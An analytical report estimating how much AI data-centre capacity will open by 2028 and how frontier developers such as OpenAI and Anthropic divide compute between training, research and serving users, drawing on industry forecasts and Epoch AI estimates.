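# Will AI training absorb the data-centre capacity being built through 2028?

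## What counts as training, what counts as inference, and how is capacity measured?

Companies use AI data centres to develop new models and to run finished ones for users. Both jobs need compute, meaning computing power or the chips that supply it, and the same chips can largely do either. By one count, nearly 30 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity is under construction for 2028. How companies divide it between the two jobs will help determine how much compute is available to chatbots, coding assistants and other deployed services. Training would absorb the new capacity if it took so much that little remained for those services.

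Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, disclose little about how they divide computing capacity between training and inference. Outsiders mostly rely on estimates, which differ partly because people mean different things by "training", "inference" and even "a gigawatt".

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving

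A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Pre-training largely determines their values. The chips work through a huge, fixed body of text, the model predicts each next token (the unit in which developers count text, about three quarters of an English word), and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Because all the text exists in advance, the chips can process many tokens in parallel. Pre-training mainly needs fast arithmetic, but it also needs fast links between chips because thousands of them have to combine their adjustments.

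Reinforcement learning usually comes later, and the model learns from its own attempts at tasks rather than from a fixed text. It receives a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and writes several attempts at each. A checker scores the attempts, for instance by running the code, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. Each update changes the model, so old attempts become outdated and the model has to write new ones. Some attempts are also wasted. Under one common method, which grades each attempt against the others at the same problem, the model learns nothing from a set of attempts that all succeed or all fail, though the set took as much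 computation to produce as any other.

Generating all this text takes up much of the training time. In measurements that Gholipour and colleagues made or collected, generation took between 49% and more than 90% of each training step, and the share was higher when answers were long. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a run in which the average step spent 134 seconds generating text and 31 seconds adjusting weights. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take up to 70% of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. The exact share depends on the model, the task and the length of the answers, so none of these figures applies directly to a frontier developer's own runs.

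Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and serving is inference for outside users. Inference has two stages. First, the chips process the user's whole input in parallel, and their arithmetic speed limits how fast they can do this. Then the model writes its reply one token at a time. The chips must read the weights from memory again for every token, so the speed of memory (its bandwidth) limits this stage. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Processing 8,000 tokens of input takes about a millisecond of arithmetic, while writing a 1,000-token reply takes a thousand readings of the weights, or nearly 0.9 seconds. Operators handle hundreds of requests together so that each reading of the weights serves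 all of them.

Google now designs separate chips for training and inference. Amin Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, announced them in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. The TPU 8t, for training, has more arithmetic throughput and more bandwidth between chips, while the TPU 8i, for inference, has more memory bandwidth and lower latency. Each chip can also run the other kind of work, but less efficiently. The mix a company buys therefore suggests how it plans to divide its compute, but the company can change that division later.

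### Why two categories are not enough

Reinforcement learning is already hard to classify as training or inference. The model's attempts are generated by the same software engines that serve customers, and the same memory limit applies. Sorting compute by the kind of calculation puts most of reinforcement learning under inference, while sorting by purpose puts all of it under training. Both methods are correct by their own definitions, but they could give very different shares of training and inference for the same company.

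Internal inference is inference that a developer runs for its own purposes. When its research and coding agents write software or set up experiments, no model weights change, so the work counts as inference even though no customer sees it. The volumes can be large. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a single month, counting input and output. Only tokens from Meta's own models would count as internal inference, because any that Meta bought from another developer would be part of that developer's serving.

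"Training" can mean only the final run, which produces a named, released model, or all of model development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that before the final run, developers also pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from), and models they never release. On the estimate they use, final runs accounted for roughly a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. A forecast of how large the biggest training run will get is therefore a poor guide to how much compute model development will take.

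Sorting by purpose, into three uses, removes most of these problems.

| Use | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | The pre-training and reinforcement learning behind a released model, including all the text the model generates along the way |
| Other R&D and internal use | Experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data, evaluation, and internal inference such as research and coding agents |
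| Serving | Inference for outside users, whether or not they pay, and whichever company hosts it |

The first two rows make up the developer's own use, and "R&D" in the broad sense covers both. They are hard to separate because companies rarely say where an experiment ended and a final run began. Serving is easier to separate from them, though hosting complicates this. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that might amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those chips serve users, but OpenAI may be unable to move them to research. The table also leaves out some AI chips, such as the large part of Meta's fleet that it uses to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

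A share of compute can mean a share of money, chips or calculations performed, and these shares can differ. Denain and Wu note that a dollar of research compute may yield fewer calculations than a dollar spent on a final run, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. They assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 20% at best. The share of chips matters most for how much capacity is left for users, because a chip that a company has reserved for an experiment cannot serve customers even while it is idle.

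### From gigawatts to chips

A data centre's capacity in gigawatts (billions of watts) is the power it can draw at any moment, not the energy it uses over time. One gigawatt would supply roughly 800,000 average American homes, based on a comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Power is a convenient measure partly because outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find cooling equipment in satellite images, work out how much heat it can remove, and check the result against permits and company statements. They expect an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

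Data-centre capacity can be measured as IT power, which runs the computers, or facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that this overhead adds 20 to 50% to IT power. Across the 99 sites it tracks, 15.7 GW of IT power corresponds to 20.4 GW of facility power, an overhead of 30%. Some IT power goes to equipment other than the AI chips. In Epoch AI's breakdown for a site with recent Nvidia hardware, the servers need 1.53 times the power of the AI chips inside them, networking and other equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and facility overhead multiplies it again by 1.4. The site therefore needs 2.44 times the power of its AI chips, which receive about 41% of the total. Companies do not always specify which measure they are using. OpenAI did not when it disclosed a fleet of 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, but Epoch AI assigns a 90% chance that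 the figure is IT power.

Chips also differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, about two quadrillion. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

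Epoch AI assumes that most operators' facilities draw 1.4 times their IT power, so 1 GW of facility power leaves 714 megawatts (MW) for IT. An H100 with its share of the server and network needs 1,453 watts, so the site could power about 492,000 of them, or 492,000 H100e. Nvidia's later GB200 chips need 2,090 watts each, so the site could power only 342,000, but each is worth 2.53 H100e, for a total of about 865,000 H100e. The table adds Amazon's Trainium2 and the lower ratio of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for the largest cloud companies.

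| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per GW of facility power (ratio 1.4) | H100e per GW of facility power (ratio 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 492,000 | 574,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 539,000 | 628,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 865,000 | 1,009,000 |

So "a gigawatt" can mean half a million H100e or a million, depending on the chips and how well the site cools them. Working sites show the same spread. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest, at 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100e, or about 1,180 per megawatt. The New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e, or about 790 per megawatt. This is only a loose check on the table, because Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from its power.

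Capacity that opens in 2028 will presumably hold newer chips than any of these, so each gigawatt will provide more computing power, though how much more is uncertain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, but also that it doubles every 2.7 years, which is closer to 29% a year. Over two years, these rates would multiply efficiency by between 1.7 and 2.

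### Capacity, average use and useful output

Epoch AI estimates that a site's average power draw is about 60 to 80% of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Chips also tend to run below their rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a server of H100s rated at 10.2 kilowatts peaked at 8.4 during training. It also cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power supply spare and inference left about 21%. Operators in that study could run about 30% more inference servers on the same supply by using software to cap the peaks. A gigawatt of inference capacity can therefore power somewhat more chips than a gigawatt of training capacity, if the operator uses the spare power.

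Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power simultaneously. This is an upper limit on their electricity demand, not a measurement of it, and is unrelated to the similar figure for sites under construction.

H100-equivalents have a weakness that matters more here, which is that they count peak arithmetic, while memory usually limits the speed of serving. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A forecast in H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth. The number of tokens a chip can generate also depends on the length of the input. In Epoch AI's model, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each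 had 128,000, as AI agents' requests may.

### Two tests

Whether training absorbs the new capacity depends on two measurable conditions: whether R&D, in the broad sense that includes internal use, takes more than half of the capacity that companies add, and whether serving capacity grows more slowly than demand for it.

The two questions can have different answers, because the first is about who gets the new chips and the second is about whether users outside the company will have too little compute. Suppose companies add 20 GW to a 10 GW fleet that is split evenly between R&D and serving. If R&D takes 60% of the addition, the answer to the first question is yes. But serving capacity still grows from 5 GW to 13 GW, or 2.6 times, which is more than enough if user demand has doubled and far too little if it has grown tenfold.

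The second is much harder to apply. Better chips and software raise the number of tokens a gigawatt can produce, so serving capacity can grow faster than power capacity. Demand is just as hard to measure, because published token counts usually combine tokens that differ widely in cost. A token from a small model answering a search query costs far less to produce than one from a large model in the middle of a long programming task.

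## How much new capacity will open by 2028?

The claim that nearly 30 GW of data-centre capacity is under construction for 2028 has no traceable source. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, a May 2026 article on AI hardware shortages that circulates as a repost, was one possible source, but it doesn't contain the figure. The article probably first appeared in The Economist, since ARPU, a technology newsletter, attributes a nearly identical sentence to that publication. Without a source, nobody can tell whether the figure covers the world or only the United States, all data centres or only those for AI, and IT power or facility power.

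The closest published match comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元* (2026), a December summary on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that Goldman expects companies worldwide to add about 20 GW of AI data centres in 2026, 35 GW in 2027 and 57 GW in 2028. Goldman considers about 35 GW of the 2028 total relatively low-risk. The rest depends on projects that have not started construction. "Nearly 30 GW" could be a slightly more cautious count of the same lower-risk capacity, so it is best treated as one estimate, towards the low end, of what builders have already started for 2028.

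### Rival counts

Other analysts' totals for capacity under construction range from 23 to 60 GW. The lowest is from the research service BloombergNEF, in Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (2026). *The data center boom* (2025), from the financial data company MSCI, gives a figure twice as high for almost the same date. The highest is a forecast for 2027 from SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, in Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel's *Datacenters 2027* (2026). Goldman also estimated capacity for the United States alone, which Reuters reported in Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026).

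| Capacity | Who counted | Date | Area | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 23 GW | BloombergNEF, in Arnold | End of September 2025 | World | All data centres under construction, in IT power |
| Over 47 GW | MSCI | December 2025 | World | All data centres under construction |
| 60 GW | SemiAnalysis, in Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | October 2026 | World | Data centres under construction |
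| 50 GW | SemiAnalysis, in Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | October 2026 | World | Forecast of what will open in 2027 |
| 52 GW | Goldman Sachs, in Business Standard | November 2026 | United States | Forecast of what could open in 2028, all data centres |
| 57 GW, of which 35 GW lower-risk | Goldman Sachs, in 东方财富网 | December 2026 | World | Forecast of what will open in 2028, AI data centres |

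Timing explains some of the spread. BloombergNEF and SemiAnalysis made their counts more than a year apart, and in that time the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) kept starting new sites. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, they are starting more construction at once than ever before. But BloombergNEF and MSCI counted only about two months apart. Converting BloombergNEF's IT power to facility power would add 20 to 50%, for a total of 28 to 35 GW, still far below MSCI's 47 GW. Most of that gap probably comes from which projects each firm includes.

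No complete list of projects exists. *Where are all the data centers*, from the critic's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, notes that the hyperscalers do not disclose how many data centres they have built or how much capacity they have. It adds that "under construction" can describe anything from a pile of scaffolding to a nearly finished building. Large campuses also open in stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would open in March 2026 and the last in September 2027. It forecast that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion would open in January 2028, with no clear completion date for the whole site. Counting all of Hyperion as under construction for 2028 therefore gives a much larger figure than counting only its first phase.

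Analysts disagree on how much capacity already exists. SemiAnalysis estimates that about 50 GW had been built worldwide up to 2024. MSCI's 47 GW would expand global capacity by roughly half, which implies an existing base of more than 90 GW a year later. No one estimates that the industry added 40 GW in that year, so the two firms must be measuring different things.

SemiAnalysis and Goldman roughly agree on how much capacity builders have started but disagree on how fast they will finish it. SemiAnalysis counts 60 GW under construction and expects 50 GW to open in 2027, so most of what builders have started would be running before 2028. Goldman forecasts that 35 GW will open in 2027, nearly all of which must already be under construction. It has about 35 GW more under construction for 2028, for a total of about 70 GW.

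Reports of Goldman's forecast for the United States differ. Reuters has 52 GW coming online *in* 2028, while *抵制声浪愈演愈烈* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, describes the same note but has 52 GW added *by* 2028. The Reuters version fits Goldman's global AI forecast better. The brokerage Jefferies estimated in June that North America would account for nearly 19 GW of about 30 GW of AI data-centre demand in 2026, according to New Kerala (2026). If the United States took a similar share of Goldman's global forecast, it would add about 36 GW of AI capacity in 2028 and 58 GW over 2027 and 2028 together. That two-year total for AI alone would exceed 52 GW, the figure for all data centres.

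### How much of it is for AI?

Data centres also store files, process payments and run websites, so a count of all data-centre capacity overstates what is available for AI. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* projects that worldwide demand for data-centre capacity will rise from 82.3 GW in 2025 to 219 GW in 2030. In this projection, non-AI demand grows from 38.3 to 63.5 GW, and AI accounts for the rest of the increase, about 82%.

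The property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* implies a similar result using a different method. It forecasts nearly 100 GW of additions between 2026 and 2030, which would double global capacity, and suggests AI could grow from about a quarter of all workloads to half. If workloads are roughly proportional to power, AI would grow from about 25 GW to 100 GW and take about three quarters of the new capacity.

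IREI, a publisher for property investors, gives a much lower estimate. It forecasts that AI capacity will grow from 8 GW in 2025 to 27 GW in 2028, while total data-centre capacity grows from 62 GW to more than 110 GW, so AI accounts for only about 40% of the increase. The 2025 AI figure looks too low, because the AI chips sold by the end of that year would need up to 30 GW. Goldman's forecast for AI in 2027 alone is larger than IREI's AI total for 2028.

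A reasonable estimate of AI's share is therefore three quarters to four fifths, or about 40 GW of Goldman's 52 GW for the United States. It is unclear whether the "nearly 30 GW" figure is IT power or facility power, and whether it covers only AI or all data centres. It could all be IT power for AI, but if it is facility power for all data centres, it includes only about 17 GW of IT power for AI. That estimate assumes that AI takes three quarters of the power and that overhead is 30%, as at the sites Epoch AI tracks.

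### Power, workers, permits and money

Analysts most often name electricity as the main obstacle to opening new capacity. Goldman warned in October that the American grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck (Mills, 2026, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*). The International Energy Agency found in November that power generation and distribution were barely keeping up with AI data centres. It counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Bank of America expects US data-centre demand through 2030 to exceed utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*).

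Many builders have stopped waiting for the grid and are putting gas plants or batteries on site. In January, the investment manager Janus Henderson forecast in *Data center power* that 24.9 GW would open in 2027, with on-site power supplying more than 10 GW of it. It expects openings to fall to 14.7 GW in 2028, with only 3.7 GW supplied on site, because fast-tracked projects will have moved into 2027. Goldman instead forecasts that much more capacity will open in 2028 than in 2027. Its forecast is ten months newer and takes into account a year of heavy construction starts, which is a good reason to prefer it.

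Builders who plan to generate power on site also have to wait for equipment. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* lists transformers, switchgear and gas turbines among the scarce items and reports that some of this equipment takes two to five years to arrive. For a site due at the end of 2028, a builder would need to have ordered the slowest items already.

Labour is harder to measure. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, employs more than 5,000 people to build 1.2 GW, and Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* scales this up to 417,000 people for 100 GW. At the same ratio, 50 GW would take about 208,000. The United States has around 8 million construction workers but only 800,000 electricians, and these sites need many of them. The estimate is crude, because crews move from site to site and builders are learning to assemble more of each data centre in factories. Even so, *The data center boom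 continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes shortages of skilled workers and equipment that threaten even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies.

Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in April 2026 that, by one count, opponents and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American projects in 2025. That month Maine's legislature voted to ban new data centres above 20 MW until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers in more than ten other states were considering similar measures. Supporters of restrictions gained political power in November, when Democrats who favour limits on data centres won elections in Texas and Georgia, both major locations for the industry. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants the state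 to stop issuing new data-centre permits until it has passed laws to protect residents, according to 财联社. Texas has 15 of the 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state. President Trump, however, strongly supports construction and has threatened heavy taxes on American companies that build abroad in breach of his rules.

A halt to new permits would mostly affect projects that have not started. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, says in *The megawatt is the bottleneck* that it has never seen a project cancelled after workers cleared the land. This is a vendor's claim, made early in the boom, and it does not cover delays. Still, it suggests that politics is a much greater threat to the roughly 20 GW of Goldman's 2028 forecast that has not broken ground than to the 35 GW already under way.

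Financing problems also pose the greatest threat to projects that haven't started. FXStreet's *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running* (2026) argues that lenders are treating announced capacity as if builders could deliver it. Delays are expensive for a company that has borrowed to build, because it owes interest before customers start paying. The hyperscalers have other income to cover the gap, although Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had together raised more than $100 billion in debt by April. Smaller cloud companies, which mainly rent out chips, have much less to fall back on. SemiAnalysis is optimistic about construction, but in October it listed fundraising among the industry's problems, and it expects interest rates to rise sharply as builders compete for capital. If some of the smaller companies fail, others may take over their half-finished buildings, but changing owners takes time.

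### The argument about delays

The industry's record gives reason to doubt that all the announced capacity will open on schedule. FXStreet counts 148 GW of hyperscale capacity announced since the start of 2024, of which 12.3 GW is running and 20.6 GW is under construction. Jefferies estimated that data-centre deliveries fell short by a total of 20.4 GW between 2021 and 2025. On 1 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that up to half of the American data centres planned for the year might be delayed or cancelled. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) discussed the Bloomberg report. The research firm itself forecast a little over 100 GW of additions worldwide in five years, about half of what companies had announced.

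SemiAnalysis disputed the Bloomberg story. The story's data came from Sightline Climate, a research company, which expected about 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 but found only about 5 GW of it under construction. SemiAnalysis used an image-recognition model on satellite pictures and found that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. If that is right, Sightline mistook gaps in its own list for idle sites. Growth during the year also partly supports SemiAnalysis. American data-centre capacity grew by nearly 30% between January and late November, according to Goldman, which would be surprising if half of the year's projects had stalled.

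The dispute has since moved on to 2027. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter, called an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW too aggressive and guessed that about 25 GW would open. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues replied with pictures of 40 campuses due in 2027, totalling more than 24 GW. Most are more than half finished and already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. These 40 are a small share of the several hundred sites SemiAnalysis considers to be at an advanced stage. They also cite record construction starts by hyperscalers and about $1 trillion of binding leases signed so far in 2026.

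SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the underlying data as the *Datacenter Industry Model*, a workbook covering more than 5,000 facilities, which it promotes repeatedly in the article. Outsiders cannot check most of the sites without paying. The article is also careless in places. Its subtitle gives the year's leases as $1.3 trillion, while the text gives slightly under $1 trillion. On the other hand, the method relies on permits, property records, power use and satellite images, which competitors can also obtain. SemiAnalysis has also warned of delays, including one at an Oracle site in New Mexico.

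Gerstner's figure of 25 GW is probably too low. The 40 campuses in those pictures would nearly reach it by themselves, so it could only be right if every other site in the world added almost nothing. The pictures are much weaker evidence for 50 GW, because half of that total depends on sites that SemiAnalysis has not shown publicly, and a building with its cooling equipment in place can still wait months for power.

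Going by Goldman's numbers, roughly 60 to 80 GW of AI capacity seems likely to open in 2027 and 2028. Both ends of that range include all 35 GW due in 2027, because a site that misses its 2027 date will probably still open by the end of 2028. The pessimistic case, about 58 GW, assumes that a third of the 35 GW under way for 2028 slips into 2029 and that no unstarted project opens in time. The higher case, about 81 GW, assumes that everything under way opens on schedule, along with half of the unstarted projects. The shares that slip are assumptions, since nobody has published a reliable rate for sites of this size. Janus Henderson's older forecast would give only 40 GW, and Goldman's full forecast gives 92 GW.

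Adding Goldman's 20 GW for 2026 to the chips already sold gives an existing base of about 50 GW. That base would grow to between 110 and 130 GW by the end of 2028 if companies can get enough chips to fill the new buildings.

### Buildings without chips

In April Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis told The Economist that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres then under construction. Rents for Nvidia's H100 had risen by around 30% since November because customers could not get newer chips. Amazon had sold nearly all the access to its Trainium2 chips, and customers had already reserved a significant part of the supply of Trainium4 chips, due in 2027.

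An AI chip needs logic, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the logic and supplies it with data. A shortage of either delays the finished chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, was already running its most advanced factories at full capacity in April. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so one begun that month could not open before spring 2028. The three big memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold most of their 2026 output, and The Economist reported that demand for high-bandwidth memory would probably exceed supply for at least three more years.

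Suppliers have been slower to expand than their customers. According to The Economist, the five biggest hyperscalers plan capital spending of $677 billion in 2026, up 190% from $234 billion in 2024. About 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment plan to spend $223 billion, up 45% from $153 billion. Hardware makers fear that a fall in demand would leave them with idle factories. TSMC's capital spending has fallen as a share of its sales, from around half in 2022 to a third in 2026.

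Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This slowdown makes some recent forecasts look dated. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected the world's inference capacity using a growth rate of 3.4-fold a year. Over two years, that rate would multiply capacity by more than 11, while 2.5-fold growth would multiply it by about six.

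To compare the new rate with the building forecasts, we can convert it to power. Newer chips deliver 29 to 40% more computing per watt each year, so if computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the power needed by each year's new chips grows by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. Starting from Goldman's 20 GW in 2026, the chips sold would need 36 to 39 GW in 2027 and 64 to 75 GW in 2028. Goldman expects 35 and 57 GW of new AI data centres in those years, so there would be just enough chips in 2027 and some to spare in 2028. If four fifths of SemiAnalysis's 50 GW for 2027 is for AI, however, the buildings would need 40 GW of chips, slightly more than the trend provides. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast that memory and logic will replace buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027 or 2028.

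All this assumes that sales keep growing 2.5-fold, which is uncertain because the factories are full. Analysts expect TSMC's capital spending to rise 18%, from $55 billion in 2026 to $65 billion in 2027. If its total output grows at a similar pace, it can sustain the growth in AI chips only by switching production lines to them from other products or by getting more computing out of each piece of silicon.

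A moderate slowdown in the growth of computing power would not change the range much. If growth fell to twofold a year, the chips sold over 2027 and 2028 would still need roughly 70 to 80 GW, enough to fill most of the 60 to 80 GW likely to open.

Empty data centres would be the clearest sign that chips had become the tighter limit, and so far few are available to rent. Vacancy in the main American markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). But vacancy measures only whether space is leased. A hall whose tenant is waiting for chips does not count as vacant, yet it adds to the world's gigawatts without running any AI.

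## How is AI compute divided today?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five frontier developers had less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10 to 15%, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30%. The frontier labs inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%.

The five developers' exact share of the AI compute in use depends on how long chips take to install. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips totalling about 20 million H100e. If operators need three months to get a chip running, about 16 million of those were in use, and if they need six months, about 12 million were. Epoch AI's newer estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. But a six-month delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were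 running, which lowers the second share to about 47%.

So even if all five companies had stopped serving customers and used every chip for research, more than half of the world's AI chips would still have been used for something else. But the five companies' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled.

### What the other chips do

If 16 million H100-equivalents were running, other users had nearly 10 million of them. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, but Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's AI compute, have given some clues.

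Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that slightly more than half would go there in 2026. Google Cloud rents chips to outside companies, including Anthropic, and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Google uses the rest internally, including for research at Google DeepMind, the Gemini chatbot, search and advertising. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.8 million H100e of Google's running chips do work unrelated to DeepMind, including the chips that Anthropic rents.

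At Meta, the main competing use is recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements each person sees. Meta credits them with much of its growth in advertising, a business worth more than $200 billion a year. Some analysts guessed in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's chips. Epoch AI estimates the share at close to half, or about 0.8 million H100e.

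That leaves more than 7 million H100e used by others. These users probably include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and people working on image and video generation, biology and robotics. Some of this compute is used for training and some for inference, but there is very little evidence about the proportions.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

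In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates for the five developers. The estimates cover all the compute each developer owns or rents for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
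| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power estimate in a leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about two sites in Memphis |

Epoch AI produces the intervals by giving each uncertain input a range of plausible values, chosen partly by guesswork, and running the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The estimate is the middle result, and 90% of the results fall inside the interval.

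Most of the uncertainty in the estimate for DeepMind comes from its share of Google's running chips. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Google owned chips worth about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, and about 69% of them were running. DeepMind used about 46% of those, or 1.58 million H100e, but its share could have been anywhere from 32% to 67%. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind alone took 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement about its cloud business, because it would leave only about 10% for every other internal use, including the Gemini chatbot.

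Anthropic's figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look small, but two Amazon campuses provide an independent check. They probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so a total above one million H100e is plausible.

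SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published the number of chips at its sites. Even so, the documentation's estimate of 635,000 H100e is slightly higher than the announcement's.

All these figures are a year old, and the fleets have changed a great deal since. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX site with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Until then xAI had used both sites for its own models. Some outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, about three times OpenAI's power a year earlier and about four times Anthropic's.

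### OpenAI's fleet and its division

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total capacity in gigawatts over several years. The table shows those figures alongside Epoch AI's conversion to H100e and press reports of OpenAI's cloud computing spending.

| Year | Power at year-end | H100e at year-end | Cloud spending in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | – |
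| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | $16.3 billion |

Computing power rose about 17-fold over the two years, faster than electrical power, which roughly tripled each year, because the newer chips did more with each watt. Epoch AI also estimated the 2025 fleet from the spending alone, using typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100e, nearly the same result as the other method, which used different inputs.

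How the fleet is divided is less certain than its size. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, probably only a small part of it on final training runs. Its total R&D expenses were $19 billion, so compute made up less than half.

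R&D's share fell, so R&D, which includes training, must have received less than half of the compute that OpenAI added in 2025. How much less depends on how spending was divided in 2024. If R&D took 70%, a plausible figure, its compute bill grew from $4.8 billion to about $8 billion. That increase is about a third of the $9.5 billion rise in total compute spending, and serving received the rest.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in testimony, about three times the 2025 figure. If the split between R&D and serving stayed even, each would get about $25 billion, more than OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2025.

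### Anthropic's filings

Anthropic, by contrast, put most of its compute spending into R&D in the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*) and less than a third into serving customers. The serving share is an estimate. If it covers only paying customers, counting free users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, would raise it somewhat. Compute and infrastructure spending totalled $8.945 billion over the six months, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the filing contains the most detailed figures on compute spending that any frontier developer has released.

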